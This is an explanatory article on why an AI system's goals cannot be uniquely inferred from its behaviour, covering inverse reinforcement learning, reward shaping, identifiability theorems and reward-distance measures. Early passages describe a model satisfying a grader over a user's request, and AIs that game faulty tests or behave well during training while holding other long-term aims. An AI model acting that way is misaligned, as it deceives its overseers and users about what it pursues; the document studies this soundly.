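# Non-uniqueness when inferring an AI system's goals from observed behavior

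## What does it mean to infer a goal from behavior?

Inferring an AI system's goal from its behavior means reasoning backward from what the system did to what it is trying to bring about. Researchers want to know the goal because it helps them predict what the system will do in untested situations. The inference is difficult because several goals can lead to the same actions.

An assistant that answers factual questions correctly may be aiming at truth, or at approval from graders, who gave high marks to true answers during training. As long as the graders know the right answers, both goals lead to the same reply to every question, so a transcript of a million correct replies fits both equally well. The goals lead to different replies only where a grader is mistaken or absent.

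*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, gives a small example. A user asked a partly trained model for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata in the prompt indicated that a "grader" would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and returned 4. If the metadata had indicated a reward for odd numbers instead, a model whose goal was to help the user and a model whose goal was to please the grader would both have returned an odd number.

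### Forward and inverse problems

A forward problem starts from causes and computes their effects. An inverse problem starts from the effects and tries to recover the causes. A standard physical example is the density of the Earth's interior, which geophysicists try to infer from gravity at or above the surface. If D(x) is the density at each point x inside the planet, Newton's law gives the gravitational potential V at any outside point y:

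V(y) = G ∫ D(x) / |x − y| dx

Here G is the gravitational constant, and the integral adds up the contributions of all the mass. This rule, called the forward map, turns a density into a gravity field and is routine to compute. Inferring the density from the field is much harder. A ball of constant density produces the same outside field as the same mass concentrated at its center, a fact known since Newton's time (Savin and Sternin, 2017, *Mother body problem*). Gravity measured outside a planet therefore can't distinguish one with a heavy core from a uniform one of equal size and mass.

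Yurtsever, Marzban and Meilă (2010), in *On the Gravitational Inverse Problem*, work out how far this freedom extends. For any smooth function that vanishes outside the planet, adding its Laplacian (the sum of its second derivatives in the three directions of space) to the density leaves the outside field unchanged. These changes make up the null space of the forward map, and there are infinitely many independent ones. The potential on one closed surface around the planet determines the potential everywhere farther out, so even perfect data amount to a function of two variables, while the density is a function of three. For each pattern of variation across the surface, the field determines only one weighted average of the density over depth, and many different distributions of mass with depth give the same average.

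The mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out in 1902 the conditions that make a problem "well-posed":

- a solution exists;
- the solution is unique;
- the solution changes continuously with the data, so that a small error in the data causes only a small error in the answer.

A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed. Michel and Fokas (2008) explain in *A Unified Approach to Various Techniques for the Non–uniqueness* that the gravity problem fails all three. Only some functions can be gravitational potentials, so a set of noisy measurements may match no density at all. They consider this a minor problem because analysts can fit a nearby function that is a valid potential. They call non-uniqueness the most serious failure. The problem is also unstable. Even if analysts restrict the search to a class with only one density per field, small measurement errors can produce large errors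 in the density. For data from satellite height, the instability is exponential.

Geophysicists can still get a single answer by adding assumptions, although mild ones may not be enough. Yurtsever and colleagues show that requiring the density to be positive everywhere does not make the answer unique. Gravity does determine the shape of a body if the analyst already knows how its density varies with distance from the center, and if every straight line through the center of mass crosses the surface exactly twice. They give the full proof for shapes close to a sphere. In that case the measurements determine only the shape, and much of the answer is assumed.

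### A model of goals and decisions

For goals, the forward map runs from a reward function to behavior. Methods that try to invert it go by the name of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual formal model, a Markov decision process. They have human preferences mainly in mind, but the mathematics is the same when the agent is a machine. The model has these parts:

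- A state s is a situation the agent can be in, and an action a is something it can do there. For an assistant, the state might be the conversation so far and the action its next reply.
- The transition function P(s' | s,a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to the next state s'.
- The reward function R(s,a,s') gives a number to each such step. It stands for the goal.
- The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps in the future counts γ to the power t as much as one now.
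- The policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. It is the complete description of the agent's behavior.

The link between reward and policy is the value Q(s,a). This is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. It satisfies the equation

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s' | s,a) · [ R(s,a,s') + γ · max Q(s',a') ]

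where the sum runs over all next states s' and the maximum over all actions a' available there. In words, the value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the best continuation.

An observer also needs a behavioral model, that is, an assumption about how the agent turns values into choices. The simplest is optimal behavior: in every state the agent takes only actions with the highest Q. People and machines both make mistakes, so many IRL methods use the Boltzmann model, a form of noisy optimality:

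π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s,b))

The sum runs over all actions b. Every action has some chance of being chosen, and better actions have a higher chance. The positive number β sets how strongly the agent favors better actions. The agent chooses almost at random when β is near zero and almost optimally when β is very large. Another common model, maximal causal entropy, gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choices random.

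In the opening example, suppose each question is a single step with one true and one false answer. One reward function assigns 1 to a true answer, and the other assigns 1 to an answer the grader approves. When the grader is right, the two functions assign the same rewards, so they give the same Q and the same policy under any of these behavioral models. With β = 3, both assistants answer these questions correctly about 95 percent of the time. When the grader believes the false answer, the assistant that aims at truth is still right about 95 percent of the time, but the one that aims at approval is right about 5 percent of the time.

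### How the inverse problem fails for goals

Sometimes no goal of the assumed kind would produce the observed behavior. Suppose an assistant, offered two tasks at a time, always picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. No single set of values for A, B and C makes each of those choices strictly the best. An analyst can explain the choices by letting a task's value depend on the alternative, but allowing goals to be this flexible can make it trivial to find one that fits. For example, a reward function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else makes any policy optimal. Finding that no goal of the assumed kind fits is therefore useful, because it suggests that the behavioral model is wrong or that the system has no goal as simple as the analyst assumed.

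Stability fails most clearly for rare actions. Solving the Boltzmann formula for the difference in value between two actions gives

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = (1/β) · ln[ π(a | s) / π(b | s) ]

If one agent takes a forbidden shortcut once in 1,000 opportunities and another takes it once in 10,000, the inferred value of the shortcut relative to the permitted action differs between them by about 2.3/β. That is slightly more than the difference between an agent that picks an action half the time and one that picks it 90 percent of the time. A few events in a long record of an agent's behavior can therefore change the estimate as much as a large change in its usual behavior.

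Uniqueness fails for two separate reasons, and they call for different remedies.

Observed behavior can fit more than one goal when the record leaves out situations in which those goals would lead to different actions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, navigate small mazes. In one maze, a locked door blocked the way, and the agent picked up the key in every run. This behavior fits an agent that wants only to reach the exit equally as well as one that also likes keys. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the agent still collected it in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were toward the key. This is weak evidence that the agent likes keys, since the key may have distracted it because keys usually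 matter in such puzzles. Still, removing the door provided evidence that more runs with the locked door would not have.

The other reason is that some ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. Adding the same constant c to the reward of every step raises every Q-value by c/(1 − γ), so the differences between actions stay the same and the agent's behavior doesn't change in any state. Under the optimal model, doubling all the rewards also leaves behavior unchanged. Skalse and Abate isolate this ambiguity by assuming that the observer knows the whole policy, and they expect it to be irreducible in general. The size of the set of indistinguishable reward functions depends on the behavioral model, and how far a finite record narrows that set also depends on which situations the record covers.

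The gravity problem has the same two layers. More gravimeters help with gaps in the measurements but give no information about the null space. Michel and Fokas point out that the density would be unique if the potential inside the planet were also known, and that the missing part must come from another kind of data, such as seismic waves. For an AI system, testing in new environments is like adding gravimeters, and evidence from inside the model is like seismic data. According to Arghal and colleagues, earlier theoretical work shows that an observer who can design the environments could in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent sees everything relevant, acts optimally and generalizes perfectly. They think language-model agents are unlikely to meet those conditions.

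### Three meanings of "goal"

Part of the disagreement about whether an AI system "really" has some goal comes from the word itself, which researchers use for three things.

In the weakest sense, a goal is a reward function that fits the behavior, which is what inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) produces. In this sense, even a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, uses "motivation" in a similar way, to mean a model of inputs and outputs that helps predict behavior. The term doesn't imply that a matching mechanism exists inside the AI.

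In a stronger sense, inferring a goal means inferring a disposition that holds across new settings. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes the philosophical view behind this sense, that having a desire depends on an agent's whole set of behavioral dispositions. One of its examples is a simulated character, run by a language model, whose initial description included planning a Valentine's Day party. If we say the party is this character's goal, we are also saying how it would act in situations that never came up, for instance that it would look for another room if the first became unavailable.

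The third meaning is an internal representation that causes the behavior. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) look for states that form before the action, that last while the model acts, and that it can carry out by different means. In a coding model, they found 122 attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text, whose output encodes the next programming step. They took that output from three tokens before the code for the step began and copied it into the model as it processed a program in another language. The model then wrote the same operation in the new language about 87 percent of the time. However, the model does not hold the encoding steadily and seems to rebuild it repeatedly from the prompt's instructions. Sen Sharma and colleagues accept that this is a goal under some philosophical accounts but not others.

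A system can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others. The thermostat's behavior fits a reward function, though the thermostat represents no goal. An agent may also represent a goal but lack the skill to show it, which is why Arghal and colleagues warn against reading consistent failure as a lack of goal-directedness.

### The training reward and the acquired goal

The reward function used to train most AI systems is already known, because the developers wrote it, but a system can learn a different goal. In a well-known experiment cited by Højmark and colleagues, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video-game level. The agent learned to run to the right, and nothing in the training levels could distinguish that goal from the goal of collecting the coin.

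*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains that because training works on behavior, it strengthens whatever internal patterns led to well-rewarded actions, regardless of why the AI took them. An AI that wants reward for its own sake can score as high as one that performs well only so that developers will deploy it and it can then pursue some other long-term aim. An AI with a collection of narrow habits that happen to suit the training tasks can score just as high. An AI with the goal its developers intended may even earn less reward than these. For example, if some of the automatic tests in a coding task are faulty, an AI that cares only about correct code will earn less reward than one that also satisfies the faulty tests.

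## How many reward functions produce the same behavior?

Infinitely many reward functions fit the same behavior, so an observer can't identify a single one, even if they know the agent's complete policy and exactly how the agent turns values into choices. But for the standard behavioral models, mathematicians have worked out exactly which reward functions fit and how they differ.

How many reward functions fit an agent's behavior depends heavily on whether the agent makes mistakes. If it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, in a known and regular pattern, the reward functions that fit differ only in when the agent receives reward and in how the reward varies with chance outcomes. Many more reward functions fit an agent that never makes mistakes.

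### What perfect behavior leaves open

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, were the first to state inverse reinforcement learning as a formal problem. They described the whole fitting set for the case where the agent acts optimally and its reward depends only on the state it is in. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, call the fitting set the "feasible set".

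If reward depends only on the current state, the agent receives the same reward now whatever it does, so its action matters only through where it leads. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides from Seoul National University, derives the resulting condition. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every state s and every alternative action a,

Σ P(s' | s,π(s)) · V(s') ≥ Σ P(s' | s,a) · V(s')

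Here V(s') is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from s' onward if it follows π, and both sums run over all next states. The chosen action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. V depends linearly on the rewards, so each condition is a linear inequality. An observer who sees perfect behavior therefore learns only a list of comparisons, not the size of any reward.

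An example with two states, A and B, shows how little behavior can reveal about the reward function. In each state the agent can stay or move to the other state, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent moves to B whenever it is in A, and then stays there. Let x be the reward for being in A and y the reward for being in B. Staying in B forever is worth y/(1 − 0.9) = 10y, and starting in A is worth x + 0.9 · 10y = x + 9y. Moving out of A and staying in B are both optimal when 10y ≥ x + 9y, which simplifies to y ≥ x. Half of all possible pairs of rewards meet this condition, so they all fit the behavior.

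The fitting set includes the case x = y, in which the agent gets the same reward everywhere. Every policy is optimal under a constant reward, so it fits any behavior. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim et al., 2021) notes that many papers use this example to show that the problem is ill-posed. An analyst can exclude it by requiring B to be strictly better than A, but a reward function in which B is better by a millionth still fits. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes Ng and Russell's remedy, which was to choose the reward function that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives. The analyst chooses this criterion without evidence from the behavior.

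### Changing when the agent receives reward

A related ambiguity had already come up in a practical problem. Engineers who train agents often add extra rewards for partial progress, because an agent that receives reward only at the end of a long task learns slowly. They need to know which additions leave the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a large family of safe ones. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and replace the reward function R with

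R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Potential shaping gives the agent extra reward for entering a state with high potential and subtracts reward for each step it takes from that state.

In the two-state world, let the reward function R1 pay 1 for each step that ends in B and 0 for each step that ends in A. Now shape it with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 20 to get a new reward function, R2:

- entering B from A pays 1 + 0.9 · 20 − 0 = 19;
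- staying in B pays 1 + 0.9 · 20 − 20 = −1;
- leaving B for A pays 0 + 0 − 20 = −20;
- staying in A pays 0.

R1 and R2 look like different goals. R1 rewards the agent for being in B. R2 gives it a large reward for entering B, a small penalty for each step it stays there and a large penalty for leaving. An agent with R2 enters B for the initial reward, then stays because the penalty for leaving is larger than the penalty for staying.

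To compare the behavior, we need each state's value when the agent acts optimally. Under R1, both states are worth 10, because an agent in B collects 1 per step forever and an agent in A collects 1 for moving to B, plus 0.9 · 10. Under R2, state B is worth −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, and state A is worth 19 + 0.9 · (−10) = 10. Each Q-value is the immediate reward plus 0.9 times the value of the next state.

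| Choice | R1 | Q under R1 | R2 | Q under R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 · 10 = 9 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 · 10 = 9 |
| Move from A to B | 1 | 1 + 0.9 · 10 = 10 | 19 | 19 + 0.9 · (−10) = 10 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 1 + 0.9 · 10 = 10 | −1 | −1 + 0.9 · (−10) = −10 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 · 10 = 9 | −20 | −20 + 0.9 · 10 = −11 |

In both states and under both reward functions, the better action's Q-value is 1 higher than the worse action's. An optimal agent behaves identically under R1 and R2. So does a Boltzmann agent, because its choice probabilities depend only on the differences between Q-values in the same state. With β = 1, it picks the better action 73 percent of the time in both states under either reward function.

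The potentials cancel because each one appears twice. Along a path through states s0, s1, s2 and so on, the discounted extra payments add up to

[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + γ²[γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)] + … = −Φ(s0)

Every term after the first cancels against a later one. Shaping therefore lowers the total from a given starting state by the same amount, Φ(s0), whatever the agent does next. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, proves that the shift is the same for every policy, not only the best one, in a setting with costs over a fixed number of steps. Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case, with Φ equal to −c/(1 − γ) in every state.

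If a designer includes the bonus but forgets the penalties, the added rewards no longer cancel. Suppose the reward is 19 for entering B, 1 for staying in B, and 0 for everything else. An agent that starts in A, moves to B and stays there gets a total discounted reward of 19 + 0.9 · 10 = 28. If it moves back and forth instead, it gets 19 on every second step, for a total of 19/(1 − 0.81) = 100. Ng, Harada and Russell trace well-known bugs in reward shaping to added rewards that don't come from a potential. In the undiscounted case, the extra rewards around any closed loop must add up to zero, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024).

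Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change to a reward function that preserves the best policy in every environment. An observer who watches an agent in just one environment faces more ambiguity, because a change only has to preserve the best policy in that environment to go undetected.

### Changing how reward varies with chance outcomes

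The additional ambiguity comes partly from chance. When an agent chooses an action, it doesn't yet know which next state will follow, so it can only weigh the average reward. Skalse and Abate define S'-redistribution as any change to the reward function that leaves the average reward of every action in every state the same:

Σ P(s' | s,a) · R'(s,a,s') = Σ P(s' | s,a) · R(s,a,s')

If a software agent can submit a job that succeeds 90 percent of the time, two different reward functions can give the same average reward for submitting it. One gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the other gives 0.5 for success and 4.5 for failure. The average is 0.9 in both cases, so the agent submits the job equally often, even though the second function rewards failure nine times as much as success. The second function need not make the agent sabotage the job, because sabotage is a separate action and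 a reward function of the form R(s,a,s') can give 0 for failures that follow it.

Redistribution also allows any change to the reward for a step that never happens. In the two-state world, staying in A never leads to B, so the reward for "stay in A and end up in B" could be a million or minus a million without affecting behavior. That reward can affect behavior if the environment changes so that staying in A sometimes leads to B.

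### What noisy behavior determines

For the standard models of agents that make mistakes, two reward functions give the same policy if and only if some combination of potential shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. Skalse and Abate prove this for Boltzmann agents (Theorem 45) and for maximal causal entropy agents (Theorem 46).

The argument for Boltzmann agents is short. The ratio of two action probabilities in a state gives the difference between their Q-values, as long as the observer knows β. An observer who knows the policy therefore knows every Q-value up to one unknown number per state, so any fitting reward function must have Q-values of the form Q(s,a) − Φ(s) for some function Φ. The equation that defines Q then gives the average reward of each action:

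average reward of a in s = Q(s,a) − γ Σ P(s' | s,a) · max Q(s',a')

Replacing Q(s,a) with Q(s,a) − Φ(s) on the right adds γ Σ P(s' | s,a) · Φ(s') − Φ(s) to the average reward, which is potential shaping. The policy does not limit the choice of Φ. The observer's choice of Φ determines the average rewards, and redistribution covers every way of dividing each average among the next states.

Agents with maximal causal entropy replace the ordinary maximum with a "soft" one. The soft maximum of the Q-values in a state is α ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α), where α is the weight on randomness. Subtracting Φ(s) from every Q-value in a state also lowers the soft maximum by Φ(s), so the same proof applies. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives this proof line by line.

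Cao and colleagues had already solved the problem for maximal-entropy agents whose reward has the form R(s,a). They proved that for any choice of state values, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. They explain that an action can be attractive because it gives reward now or because it leads to a good state, and a Q-value combines the two. In the two-state world, moving from A to B has a Q-value of 10 under both reward functions, made up of 1 now and 9 later under R1, and 19 now and −9 later under R2.

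Economists knew this result earlier. Kang reports that Magnac and Thesmar proved it in 2002 for models in which people choose the best option after a random, private change to each option's appeal. Kang shows that with a suitable distribution of these changes, the economists' model gives the same choice probabilities as the maximal-entropy model. The two differ only in their explanation of the randomness, so an observer can't tell from behavior whether an agent values being unpredictable or responds to influences the observer doesn't see.

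The remaining ambiguity is fairly harmless while the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate prove that all reward functions that fit a Boltzmann or maximal-entropy agent rank every policy in the same order, including policies the agent never follows. An observer who picked R2 when the true reward was R1 would still judge correctly which of two policies serves the agent's goal better. The guarantee holds only for the transition probabilities and discount factor under which the observer inferred the reward, and only if the behavioral model is right.

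An observer can detect rescaling in these agents if they know how noisy the agents are. Doubling R1 raises the gap between the actions from 1 to 2, and a Boltzmann agent with β = 1 then picks the better action 88 percent of the time instead of 73. If the observer doesn't know β, they can't tell larger rewards from less noise.

### Why perfect behavior determines less

When no actions tie for best, an optimal agent always picks the same action in a given state, so an observer learns which action is best but not how much better it is. Cao and colleagues point out that as the rewards change, an optimal agent's choice jumps from one action to another and stays the same between jumps.

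Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extended the result of Ng, Harada and Russell to all the changes that preserve optimal policies in a given task. In the later paper by Skalse and Abate, these are called optimality-preserving transformations, and Theorem 47 states that an agent's optimal actions determine its reward function up to exactly this class. Anyone can construct one in three steps:

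1. Choose any number ψ(s) as the new value of each state.
2. For each action that was optimal, set the average reward to exactly ψ(s) − γ Σ P(s' | s,a) · ψ(s').
3. For each action that was not optimal, set the average reward to anything below that expression.

The optimal actions then achieve the new values, and every other action falls short by any amount, small or large. Potential shaping, redistribution and positive rescaling are all special cases, but step 3 also allows many other changes to the reward function.

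In the two-state world, set ψ to 0 in both states. Moving from A to B and staying in B must then have reward 0, while staying in A and leaving B can have any negative rewards. Let a third reward function, R3, give −5 for staying in A and −0.01 for leaving B. An optimal agent behaves the same under R3 as under R1, but a Boltzmann agent with β = 1 does not. Under R1 it picks the worse action 27 percent of the time in both states. Under R3 it stays in A less than 1 percent of the time and leaves B almost half the time. Its mistakes under R3 show that staying in A is much worse than moving to B, and that leaving B is only slightly worse than staying there. An optimal agent makes no mistakes, so its behavior doesn't show how much worse the other actions are.

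R1 and R3 also rank suboptimal policies differently. If the agent starts in B 60 percent of the time and in A otherwise, staying is better under R1, where always staying is worth 6 and always moving about 4.95. Moving is much better under R3, where always staying is worth −20 and always moving about −0.05. Skalse and Abate prove that reward functions with the same optimal behavior can differ in this way in every environment except one with a single state and two actions. They expect the differences to be large in most cases. An observer who infers a goal from optimal behavior may therefore misjudge which of two suboptimal policies is worse, even if the environment doesn't change.

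Theorem 47 also assumes that the agent uses every action tied for best. Without this assumption, an observer can't tell whether an agent avoids an action because the action is worse or because the agent broke a tie arbitrarily. The constant reward then fits again, since an agent indifferent to everything might happen to move to B and stay there. With the assumption, the constant reward fits only an agent that uses all its actions in every state. It fits a Boltzmann agent only if that agent chooses uniformly at random.

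The advantage of noisy behavior depends on the noise having the assumed form and on knowing the complete policy. A finite record gives only a rough estimate of how often an agent takes rare actions. For example, a Boltzmann agent with β = 3 that chooses between two actions will take one that is worse by 5 about three times in ten million choices.

### Counting what remains free

We can measure the ambiguity by counting how many numbers an observer could change independently without changing the behavior. For example, suppose a Boltzmann agent with a known β acts in an environment with 10 states and 4 actions.

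With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function R(s,a,s') consists of 10 · 4 · 10 = 400 numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state. The policy has 4 probabilities in each state, but only 3 can vary independently because they must add up to 1. That gives 10 · 3 = 30 independent numbers, each of which fixes a difference between two Q-values, so the policy leaves 370 of the reward function's 400 degrees of freedom undetermined.

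The theorem explains these 370 free numbers. There are 40 pairs of state and action. For each pair, the 10 rewards for the different next states matter only through their average, which leaves 9 free numbers per pair, or 360 in all. The policy provides only 30 of the 40 facts needed to determine the 40 averages. The other 10 free numbers are the potentials Φ(s), one for each state.

If the observer assumes that reward has the form R(s,a), the 360 numbers disappear, and 10 of the 40 remain free. In the general count given by Cao and colleagues, R(s,a) has nk numbers for n states and k actions. The policy fixes n(k − 1) of them and leaves n free.

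| Assumed form of the reward | Numbers in it | Fixed by the policy | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(s,a,s') | 400 | 30 | 370 |
| R(s,a) | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| R(s) | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The last row holds when actions affect the next state in sufficiently varied ways. Kang's exact condition is that only a constant potential produces a shaping term that is the same for every action. The one free number is then a constant added to all rewards. A state-only reward function has only 10 numbers to account for the 30 in the policy, so most policies fit no such function, and a good fit is evidence that the reward depends only on state. R(s,a) can't be tested this way because, as Skalse and Abate point out, any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is the exact Boltzmann policy of some reward function.

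An optimal agent's behavior gives inequalities instead of equations. If every state has a single best action, the policy fixes none of the 40 numbers in R(s,a). It confines them to one region of the 40-dimensional space of reward functions, within which all 40 can vary. There are 4^10, or 1,048,576, ways to choose one best action in each of the 10 states, so the policy narrows the reward function to one of about a million regions. That is as much information as 20 yes-or-no answers, compared with 30 exact quantities from the Boltzmann agent. Each additional action that ties for best adds one equation and removes one dimension from the region.

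Infinitely many reward functions fit in all these cases, whether the only freedom is to add a constant, which hardly matters, or all 40 numbers can vary. The dimension of the set of reward functions that fit distinguishes these cases and shows how much more information the observer needs. Similarly, in the gravity problem, knowing that the field varies in two dimensions and the density in three is more useful than knowing that many densities fit.

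If the reward has the form R(s,a) and 10 numbers are free, economists can determine the reward by adding 10 facts, provided they are the right ones. They usually specify the reward of one "anchor" action in each state, and the policy then determines every other reward. Kang's example is a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, in which the modeler specifies the cost of a new engine in advance.

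The inferred rewards are correct only if the declared ones are. In the two-state world, suppose an analyst declares that staying gives a reward of 0 in both states. The only reward function that then fits the behavior of a Boltzmann agent with R1 gives 10 for entering B and −10 for leaving it. It fits perfectly but is wrong, because staying in B actually gives a reward of 1.

The number of free dimensions doesn't measure how much the ambiguity matters. Of the 370 free numbers in the first row of the table, 360 concern only how reward varies with chance, and none of the 370 affects the ranking of policies in the original environment. A tiny share of free numbers can also be a huge count. If we treat a language model as a Boltzmann agent that chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, with the text so far as the state, then knowing its complete policy leaves only one in 100,000 of the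 numbers in R(s,a) free, but that amounts to one free number for every possible text.

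## When does the choice among fitting goals change predictions?

Two reward functions that fit a Boltzmann agent's behavior equally well can lead to opposite predictions if the agent's environment or discount factor changes, even slightly. If both stay the same as when the agent was observed, any reward function that fits its behavior predicts as well as the true one.

The first half of this is Corollary 48 in Skalse and Abate, which depends on the shared ranking of policies described above. An observer who wants to train a second agent for the same task can use any of the fitting reward functions.

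### Measuring the distance between two goals

To find out how much goes wrong when the environment or the discount factor changes, we need a measure of how different two reward functions are. Comparing the rewards number by number doesn't work. In the two-state world, R1 gives 1 for each step that ends in B, and R2, a shaped version of R1, gives 19 for entering B, −1 for staying there and −20 for leaving. The two differ by as much as 20 on a single step, yet they produce the same behavior. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for ending in B produce opposite behavior, although they differ by only 0.002.

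Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, introduced a family of distances that avoids both errors. The name is short for "standardised reward comparison". The calculation has three steps:

1. Remove the differences that never affect how policies rank. One way is to choose any fixed policy, work out the value V(s) of each state under it, and replace each reward with the average of R(s,a,s') − V(s) + γV(s') over the possible next states. Averaging removes redistribution, and the V terms cancel any potential shaping.
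2. Divide the resulting numbers by their overall size, such as the square root of the sum of their squares, so that doubling all the rewards makes no difference.
3. Measure how far apart the two results are. Half the straight-line distance gives a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose the fixed policy in the two-state world is to choose at random. Both states are then worth 5 under R1, while under R2 they are worth 5 and −15. Step 1 still turns R1 and R2 into the same four numbers. It gives different numbers for R3, whose reward is −5 for staying in A, −0.01 for leaving B and 0 otherwise.

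| Choice | R1 and R2 after step 1 | R3 after step 1 | R3 after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | −0.5 | −3.62 | −0.68 |
| Move from A to B | 0.5 | 3.62 | 0.68 |
| Stay in B | 0.5 | 1.13 | 0.21 |
| Move from B to A | −0.5 | −1.13 | −0.21 |

The numbers for R1 and R2 already have size 1, so step 2 does not change them. The distance between R1 and R2 is 0, and the distance between R1 and R3 is about 0.24. The distance between R1 and its negative is 1, the maximum.

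The distance is useful because it limits regret, the loss an observer suffers by relying on the wrong reward function. Let J be the value of a policy under the true reward function, and suppose the inferred reward function ranks policy π2 at least as high as π1. Then

J(π1) − J(π2) ≤ U · (J_max − J_min) · d

where d is the STARC distance, J_max and J_min are the values of the best and worst policies, and U is a constant that depends on the environment but not on the reward functions. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant L. For some pair of policies that the inferred function ranks this way, the loss is at least L · (J_max − J_min) · d. A small distance therefore guarantees a small worst-case loss, and a large distance guarantees that some choice between policies would go badly. Any other distance with both properties can differ from STARC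 only by constant factors.

Geometry explains why both bounds hold. We can describe a policy by how often it takes each possible step, counting later steps for less. Its value is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that step. Each reward function defines a direction in the space of policies along which value increases, and the STARC distance reflects the angle between two of these directions. If the angle is small, a policy change that raises value under one function can lower it only slightly under the other, but if the angle is large, some such change lowers it substantially. In the earlier comparison of always moving with always staying, an observer who followed R3 when R1 was the true reward would lose 1.05, about a tenth of the range between the worst policy, with value 0, and the best, with value 10.

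Skalse and colleagues measured how closely the distance between two reward functions tracks regret, using 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC, an older distance that ignores differences due to shaping but not those due to redistribution. Distances estimated from samples are less reliable. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of itself was about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 2, though the true distance was 0. The estimates still ranked the test cases correctly.

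Skalse and Abate measure the size of a fitting set by its diameter, the largest distance between any two of its members. In the original environment, the diameter is 0 for Boltzmann and maximal-entropy agents but usually above 0 for optimal agents.

### How a small change reverses a prediction

Skalse and Abate then let the environment change. If the transition probabilities change in even one state, the fitting reward functions no longer all have the same best policy (Theorem 52), and the diameter of every fitting set rises to 1 (Theorem 53). Changing the discount factor has the same two effects (Theorems 54 and 55), as long as the agent's action affects what happens next in at least one state. These results cover optimal, Boltzmann and maximal-entropy agents and hold for any observed behavior.

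The two-state example shows how this happens. R1 and R2 gave identical behavior at γ = 0.9. Suppose the agent comes to care more about the future and γ rises to 0.99:

| Choice | Q under R1 | Q under R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 99 | 0 |
| Move from A to B | 100 | −0.8 |
| Stay in B | 100 | −20.8 |
| Move from B to A | 99 | −20 |

An optimal agent with R1 still goes to B and stays there, but one with R2 now leaves B and stays in A. Under R2, an agent that stays in B loses 1 per step. This adds up to 10 at the old discount factor but 100 at the new one, much more than the one-time penalty of 20 for leaving. A Boltzmann agent with β = 1 changes in the same way, picking the action that ends in B 73 percent of the time under R1 and only 31 percent under R2.

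Shaping is guaranteed to leave behavior unchanged only if the γ in the shaping term equals the agent's own discount factor. R2 adds 0.9Φ(s') − Φ(s) to R1, with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 20. For an agent with a new discount factor γ', the added term is the sum of a proper shaping term, γ'Φ(s') − Φ(s), which doesn't affect the ranking of policies, and a remainder, −(γ' − 0.9)Φ(s'), which can change it. R2 is therefore equivalent to a reward of 1 − 20(γ' − 0.9) for each step that ends in B and 0 for each step that ends in A. The reward for B is zero at γ' = 0.95 and negative above it. At γ' = 0.99 it is −0.8, so R2 ranks all policies in the reverse order from R1, and the distance between the two reward functions is 1.

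The agent's original behavior fits any value of Φ(B), not just 20. If Φ(B) is a positive number X, the prediction reverses once γ' exceeds 0.9 + 1/X. With X = 1,000, that threshold is 0.901. For any increase in γ, however small, the fitting set therefore contains a reward function that reverses the prediction. Negative values of X do the same for decreases.

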